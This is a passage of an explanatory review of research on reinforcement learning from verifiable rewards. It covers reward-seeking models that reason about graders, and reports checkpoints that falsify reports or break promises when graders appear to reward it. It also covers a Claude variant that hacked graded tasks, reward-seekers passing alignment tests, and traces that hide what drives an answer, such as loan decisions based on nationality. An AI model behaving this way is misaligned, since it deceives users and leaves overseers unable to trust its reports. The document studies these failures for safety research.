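In the train problems, someone who reads the output can see what went wrong. An older thought experiment concerns a shortcut that nobody could detect from the graded answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after any series of actions. To do this well, it may have to represent facts that the cameras don't reveal, for example that a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens.

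To learn such facts, people train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal activity. They reward it for right answers to questions they can check. They want the reporter to be a translator, which puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into words. But a reporter could also earn the reward by working out what a person watching the cameras would believe and giving that as its answer.

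| What happened | What the cameras show | Translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Answer a person would reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An ordinary theft | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A theft with a picture over the lens | The diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The two reporters agree on every question that people answer correctly, so adding more such questions, vaults or kinds of theft does not separate them. A problem that does separate them helps only if its reward is correct. The last row would separate them, but people would label it wrongly, so adding it to the training set would reward the simulator and penalize the translator.

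Giving graders more cameras or help from other AI systems extends what they can check, but a simulator can still learn to predict what they would believe with that help. Simplicity may not favor the translator either. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that translation could become more complicated as the predictor's representation of the world diverges from the human one, while a model of human beliefs need not.

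Mathematics with a reliable answer key avoids this problem, since predicting the key and solving the question give the same answer. When the key is wrong, as in the wind problem, the two answers differ, and a model that predicted answer keys would score higher than one that calculated.

### Strategies shared by every environment

A policy could work out what the grader rewards in every environment and then produce it. This shortcut would apply wherever a grader exists, whether in mathematics, programming or office work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and defines it as representing the grader and adjusting behavior to beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that pursues approval to protect some other goal.

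Training need not produce such a policy. A model can learn actions that earn a high reward without representing the reward, as the agent that ran to the end of the level did. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, built the toy model in *Physics of RL* to find out when training would favor reward-seeking. He started from the behavioral selection model of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In that model, a pattern of thought spreads more the more it causes behavior that training selects, and its final frequency also depends on how likely it was at the start.

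Meinke sorts solutions by whether they contain reasoning about the grader and gives each group its own success rate. Both rates improve with practice and can eventually reach 100%. In a single environment, reasoning about the grader can take over either by starting with a higher success rate and spreading before the ordinary method catches up, or by starting at the same rate and improving faster.

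With many environments, an update in one also changes behavior in the others. A stripped-down version of the model shows what this does. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that use the shared strategy, and let $g$ be its lead in success rate over the local methods, which here don't carry over between environments. A gradient update to the log-odds of $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)g$. If each of $N$ environments passes a fraction $c$ of its update to every other, each one receives $1 + c(N-1)$ times as much. While $p$ is small, $1/p$ then falls at a rate of $[1+c(N-1)]\,g$, and the strategy takes over if

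$$[1 + c(N-1)]\,G > \frac{1}{p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is its share at the start and $G$ is its lead added up over the time the local methods need to catch up.

Suppose $c$ is 0.1, $G$ is 10 and one solution in 1,000 uses the strategy at the start. With a single environment, $1/p$ falls from 1,000 to 990 and the strategy stays rare. With about 1,000 environments, it becomes dominant. If it starts at one in 10,000, it needs about 10,000 environments. Meinke found a similar tradeoff between starting probability and diversity in his own, fuller equations. He also ran simulations in which environments differed in difficulty and transfer depended on how similar two environments were. Diversity still favored reasoning about the grader, as long as that reasoning raised the success rate on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

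The inequality has no term specific to graders, so it also applies to arithmetic, which a commenter on the post gave as an example of something that generalizes well and isn't reward-seeking. Carrying in addition is useful in sums, long multiplication, word problems about money and tracing a program by hand. If the model uses one routine for all of these, each of them strengthens that routine, just as each would strengthen reasoning about the grader. Task diversity therefore favors strategies that work on many tasks and succeed often, and a strategy's validity matters only where it affects how widely it works or how often it succeeds.

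*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalizes such arguments. It describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common, a question Soubki and colleagues studied with the Price equation. It predicts that, with the same computing budget, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

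With a fixed budget of 10,000 updates, a method that is useful in only one environment gets 1,000 updates of practice if there are ten environments, but only ten if there are 1,000. A strategy that works in every environment can get practice from all 10,000 updates in both cases. The argument for varied problems depends on this effect, because it also leaves too few updates to learn a separate trick for each task family. Anyone who accepts the effect for column addition must also accept it for reasoning about graders.

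Differences in reward can separate the intended procedure from reasoning about the grader. On a sum with an exact answer key, a model that thinks about the grader learns only that it needs the right sum, which was already clear from the question, and it still has to carry digits correctly. Thinking about the grader helps where the reward differs from the instructions, as in the train problems. If they differ in 5% of environments, and exploiting the difference raises the success rate there from 40% to 100%, the average gain over all environments is 3 percentage points. That is small, but a strategy shared across environments accumulates the gain from all of them. Fixing the 5% would remove this gain.

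The toy model leaves out much that could change the result. It assumes that when a model gets better at solving a task without reasoning about the grader, it gets no better at solving it with such reasoning. Meinke calls this assumption probably quite unrealistic. If skills transferred between the two approaches, reward-seeking would be easier to reach. By contrast, another commenter argued that if reward-seeking merely draws on local skill in each environment, the model may do better to develop that skill and skip the extra reasoning. Meinke doubts that analyzing existing training runs could settle such questions. He proposes small language-model experiments in which researchers set the success rates and starting frequencies.

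Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that all fit the training process as well as possible. It says there is no particular reason to expect reward-seeking over the others, and that none of them is certain to arise. This makes premise 3 of the argument about variety harder to defend, because even if the intended procedure is simpler than any patchwork of narrow tricks, it also has to compete with general policies that are about as simple.

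### Testing which authority a model follows

Models sometimes reason about graders in their traces. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run was asked for a random odd number. Its input contained what looked like stray data about a "grader" that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

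Counting such remarks is a poor measure, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, or write it down without acting on it. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is also unreliable, since the model may not believe the prompt. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles, textbooks and research papers that treated a chosen claim as true.

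One of their tests concerned two ways of building a list in Python, a compact form called a list comprehension and an ordinary loop. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers comprehensions}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers loops})$$

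where each rate is how often the copy uses comprehensions and not loops. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that sides with users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. The conflict between two authorities is there for a reason. If the documents mentioned only the grader, the model might switch to comprehensions because it assumed users liked them too, or because it had just read so much about them.

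They applied this to several checkpoints of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. On three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents described conflicts among users, developers and a fictional EU regulation, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed small and fairly flat. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints learn more readily from any document.

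The researchers repeated the test with honesty because coding style is harmless. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. In the other, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Some copies of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the opposite. The early checkpoint behaved much the same under both beliefs. The late one was far more honest when it believed that graders rewarded honesty.

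Two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed rewards served as a check on the method. The model based on gpt-oss-120b had an average gap on comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less, and Redwood Research had also judged that it learned to exploit rewards less strongly.

vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the trend. Olmo 3 suits a replication because its developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The null result shows that RLVR doesn't always make a model more responsive to graders, but the o3 result could still be correct, since the two models differ in their earlier training, the tasks they practiced on and the amount of reinforcement learning. Under Meinke's model, the explanation would be a low $N$ or a small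 lead $G$, but one could say that after any null result. A fair test would vary the number of environments and keep the rest fixed, which neither experiment did.

Olmo's RLVR did affect a related trait, which is how often the model mentions that it may be undergoing a test. The study of evaluation awareness reports that Olmo-3.1 32B does this about twice as often as Olmo-3 32B. RLVR is only one of the causes, since supervised training also raised the rate substantially before training on preferences between responses brought it back down. Noticing a test is also different from doing what the grader rewards, because a model can mention the test and then ignore it.

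### The reply that better verifiers solve the problem

A supporter of the argument could argue that the fault lies in the verifier, and that if a list of trains earns the reward, the designer should fix the check so that the shortcut fails. This is right for the trains. Renaming the objects takes a few lines of code, and it worked in the controlled run. When a shortcut succeeds everywhere because of a fault in one shared checker, a single correction fixes the check for every problem, whereas a designer with 400 environments and a different fault in each would need 400 corrections.

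Recent models also cheat less on tests designed to catch cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers did so at least 10% of the time. Low rates are consistent with the view that developers can remove the incentive to cheat. However, a model could also cheat rarely because it recognizes the test and infers that the grader rewards honesty, which is why Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may score well on alignment tests.

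The reply is weaker when nobody can write the better verifier. In the vault example, writing one would require someone who knows whether the diamond is there even when the cameras mislead, and such a person would make the reporter unnecessary. The reply is strongest for proofs in a formal language and programs with a complete specification, because a computer can check everything the designer cares about. A diagnosis or a summary of a long document is closer to the vault case.

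With a perfect verifier, reasoning about the grader would earn the same reward as doing the task for its own sake, so training would favor neither. If the habit of reasoning about the grader became common while some verifiers were faulty, repairing them later would therefore not remove it. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about generalization, which is that even with a perfect grader, the model could behave badly in situations where no one is grading.

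To penalize reward-seeking directly, a designer would need problems on which it loses reward. One problem could include the stray note about even numbers but reward the odd number that the user asked for. A model that obeys such notes would then do worse than one that ignores them. But the model could earn full reward again either by no longer trying to satisfy graders or by learning that these notes don't describe the real grader. Højmark and colleagues expect this difficulty with training against misbehavior in general, since such training may change only what the model believes about the reward.

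For the narrower question of whether a model calculates correctly, reward-seeking is less of a threat when the verifier is exact. A model that optimizes only for matching the answer key still has to carry to get a ten-digit sum right, so training pushes it to learn carrying as much as it would any other model. The danger is that it might use the sound method only when it predicts an exact check, and an easier method when it predicts a careless check or none.

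An experiment at Anthropic suggests how far such a habit extends. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of them faulty. The model cheated and hacked on many kinds of graded tasks. But on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape to the open internet. The researchers could get it to do such things when they added a prompt saying that its work would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

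## Whether the written reasoning carries the computation

Even if training selects a sound procedure, the trace may not describe it or play any part in it. The table shows how a right answer, a valid internal procedure and a valid trace that the model uses can each occur without the next. The problem is 48 + 27, and the model always answers 75:

| How the model gets 75 | What it writes first | Valid procedure | Valid trace | Trace used |
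|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a leaked answer | 8 + 7 = 15, carry 1, 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | No | Yes | No |
| Adds internally, with the carry | 8 + 7 = 15, 4 + 2 = 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Adds internally, with the carry | 8 + 7 = 15, carry 1, 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Works in writing | 8 + 7 = 15, carry 1, 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works in writing | 8 + 7 = 14, 40 + 20 = 61, 14 + 61 = 75 | No | No | Yes |

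All five cases receive the same outcome reward. A reader can spot the false steps, but can't tell recall from calculation when the text is identical. Researchers test whether a model uses its trace by changing or removing part of the text and checking whether the answer changes.

### Cutting the trace short

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, introduces two measures. Causal importance (CIR) tests whether the model's answer depends on its trace. They cut a trace of $T$ tokens after the first $k$, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives its original final answer. They then compare this with the probability $p_T$ after the full trace:

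$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 95% from the first token on, CIR is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the trace and 95% for the second, CIR is about 0.31 bits. A useful trace can also get a low score. If the probability jumps to 95% after a tenth of the trace and the model spends the rest checking its work, CIR is only 0.06 bits.

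Sufficiency (SR) tests whether a reader could recover the answer from the trace alone. A second model reads the trace with the answer deleted and follows the reasoning to a conclusion, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of traces for which the two conclusions agree. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks from *Reasoning Gym*, a library of problem generators, one task at a time. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task that requires a series of matrix operations, accuracy improved while the trace shrank to a general plan without any intermediate matrices. A Llama model trained on a number puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder in its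 instructions.

They then repeated the training but told the models to answer immediately, without writing a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models trained without a trace finished about 5 points ahead on average. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the models that wrote a trace finished 18 points ahead. The low scores therefore came mostly from tasks where writing a trace had not helped the model learn.

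The 50-point threshold may not apply elsewhere. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a little supervised training before RLVR. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions, and trained the model to imitate the steps without the final answers. The table gives approximate values after RLVR:

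| Traces imitated before RLVR | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without the imitation stage and reached 50% to 63% with more examples. Useful written methods therefore existed for these tasks, but RLVR alone had led to a worse one. This looks like a failure of premise 4, with training unable to find the better method.

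The second remedy adds one of the two measures to the reward. Training on either measure generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after removing paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. But the remedy gives up the main advantage of an outcome reward, which is that nobody has to evaluate the trace. The reward for causal importance also favors a late jump in the answer's probability, which a model could produce by leaving its answer open until the last line, even if the earlier lines contributed nothing.

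### Training on the wrong traces

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trace has to be about the right problem to be helpful. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it considered and its distance estimates. A program can replay such a trace and reject it at the first illegal step, such as entering a wall. For a second group of models, they shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with one from a different maze. They then trained both groups further with GRPO.

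The table shows results on new mazes of the kind used in training. Validity is the share of correct paths whose trace passes the replay.

| Mazes | Traces in training | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO | Validity before GRPO | Validity after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Matching | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Without loops | Mismatched | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
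| With loops | Matching | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| With loops | Mismatched | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

A model trained on the loop-free mazes with no traces solved only 10%, so even irrelevant traces helped a great deal. GRPO improved accuracy in every case, but it nearly halved the share of valid traces on mazes with loops.

Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. Accuracy fell when they mismatched some of the traces, then recovered as the mismatched share approached 100%. They don't establish what the irrelevant text contributes. The answer is also a long list of moves, so the model can do some of the computation while writing it.

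Meaning mattered much more in a similar experiment with word problems. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on generated problems that required up to 15 operations, with traces that a program could check step by step:

| Traces in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, exactly 15 | Accuracy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
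| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%. Here the mismatched traces were worse than no traces. The model trained on them still solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. Models of this size evidently need a relevant trace for long problems but not for short ones.

The model trained on correct traces also wrote more invalid ones as the problems got longer. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Almost half of the invalid traces at 23 operations were malformed or referred to quantities incorrectly, which a reader might notice. The rest passed every check of form and arithmetic but didn't follow from the problem. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands.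 A trace that used the number of manatees where it needed the number of glands per manatee would still get the right value. This model had learned only by imitation, so an outcome reward did not cause its invalid traces.

### Leftover reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 forum post, suggests how useless text could survive training. If explicit steps help the model at first, they correlate with reward, and the updates make them more common. The network may later learn to get the answer in a single pass. Solutions with and without the steps then earn the same reward, so nothing removes the text. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between the steps and the reward has fallen to zero. The post compares such text to a vestigial organ, which persists after losing its function.

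The main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to assess loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model learned to follow this rule 99.5% of the time but never gave nationality as a reason. When Arditi later made the trained model answer without writing out its reasoning, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that no longer asked for reasoning. Since half the applicants were Canadian, ignoring nationality would give 50%. The post concludes that the model mostly doesn't need its written reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

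In another test, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application and left the trace as it was. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the recommendation mostly followed the trace when there was one. But the traces themselves depended on nationality. For a Canadian whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the trace described the shortfall as a minor concern, while for an otherwise identical American it described the risk of default as relatively high. The model can often do without a trace, but when one is present, it helps determine the recommendation without revealing the influence of nationality.

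Training also changed how often models mentioned the factor that decided the reward. They tended to mention it more if doing so had correlated with right answers before training, and less otherwise. The changes were mostly small, as we would expect from the account of leftover reasoning if the network soon learned the rule without needing to write it down.

A commenter on the post objected that a length penalty would probably remove most useless text. According to the post, it might, but it could also encourage models to pack hidden information into fewer words.

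### Committing to an answer early

If a model takes a shortcut and then writes a justification, it should assign high probability to its answer long before the trace ends. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use this to detect shortcuts. After each step of the trace, their method inserts the marker that opens the answer and computes the negative entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. This value is high when nearly all the probability is on one token, which means the model has committed to an answer. The method then takes the area under the negative-entropy curve over the whole trace, and a large area indicates early commitment. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so it also works when a shortcut leads to a wrong one.

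They tested the method on three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt attributed the answer to a Stanford professor. In the second, RLVR taught the model to use an unexplained answer in the prompt, such as a question number that always matched the solution. In the third, the model trained with a faulty verifier, which in mathematics also accepted any multiple of 5. A solution counted as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or fault and failed without it.

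The table compares the method with GPT-4o reading the traces, on solutions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The F1 score combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of flagged solutions that are shortcuts, and a perfect score is 1.

| Source of the shortcut | Reading the trace, mathematics | Early commitment, mathematics | Reading the trace, code | Early commitment, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
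| The professor's answer | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Answer placed in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Faulty verifier | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

An older method that samples eight answers at every step did about as well in mathematics but took roughly ten times as long. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on code to code answers being longer, which makes the model's certainty harder to estimate.

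A model can commit early without taking a shortcut, as when it correctly adds 48 and 27 in a single pass. This should be less common in the mathematics tests, which used only challenging questions. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* finds that models often keep writing after the final answer can already be read from their internal activity, and that how often they do so depends on the task's difficulty. Stopping at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

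The method would also miss a shortcut that the model writes out. For example, a model that adds long numbers column by column but ignores the carries doesn't settle on its full answer until it has finished. Checking for early commitment can therefore show that a model skipped the work, but can't show that it used a bad method.

### Problems that need writing

Answering without using the trace is a kind of shortcut, so it has its own $d$, the share of training problems on which it fails. If the model can learn to solve every problem in a single pass, $d$ is zero, and it stays zero when new task families can also be solved that way. Longer problems can raise $d$. For example, a model that adds without writing out the steps may fail on longer numbers.

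As in the two-chain task, the limit comes from the transformer's fixed number of layers, and each written token allows another pass through them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that with enough written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve problems it otherwise could not.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask what a trained model can still do if someone replaces its trace with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed number of passes can reach, and prove that

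$$\text{loss of accuracy} \geq \text{accuracy with the trace} - \text{ceiling}$$

This holds however the model was trained. In one task from He and colleagues, the model receives a list of rearrangements of five objects and has to work out their combined effect, which has 60 possibilities. Without the content of its trace, a model can do no better on long lists than guess, with a 1 in 60 chance of being right. A model that scores 99% must therefore lose at least 97 percentage points when that content is removed. As predicted, small transformers, including those trained with GRPO, solved lists of every length tested when they wrote the running result, and fell to guessing when the researchers erased it.

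The same test is harder to interpret on ordinary mathematics, where nobody knows the ceiling. Erasing the trace lowered open reasoning models' scores on MATH-500 and AIME by 52 to 82 points, but a finished trace often contains the answer, so erasing it removes the answer along with the steps. The theorem also concerns what happens as problems grow, and a designer can't use it to work out how long problems must be for a particular model. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) begin to address this by calculating upper bounds on the longest computation that Google's Gemma 3 models can do without readable intermediate steps.

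Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, varied the breadth of the training data directly. They put hints in questions and had a second model judge from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers it caught, multiplied by the share of the others it correctly cleared. If both shares were 80%, the score would be 0.64. The table gives average gains over two models:

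| RLVR training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The broadest mixture gained the most overall, but instruction following, which trains a model to obey explicit constraints, accounts for much of its lead. It is also unclear whether the models relied more on their traces. In higher-scoring models, the answer tended to draw more on the question and less on the trace, as measured by attention. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of transparency. But when they changed a trace's conclusion, the answers of the higher-scoring Qwen models were more likely to change with it.

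Harder problems don't always make models use their traces more. The same score reached only 0.21 with hard mathematics problems, compared with 0.39 with easy ones, probably because the model found too few right answers to learn from. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* reports that the share of traces that mentioned a leaked answer rose slightly and soon leveled off, although Anthropic had expected outcome-based training on more complex tasks to make traces more faithful.

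Task diversity can therefore influence the trace only through problems that the model can sometimes solve with a trace but cannot solve without one. Even then, training favors text that helps the model, whether or not a person can follow it. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces whose opening sentences they had scrambled, destroying about a fifth of each trace. None of the model's own traces were valid, yet it solved 83.9% of problems with 20 operations, compared with 18.0% for the model without traces.
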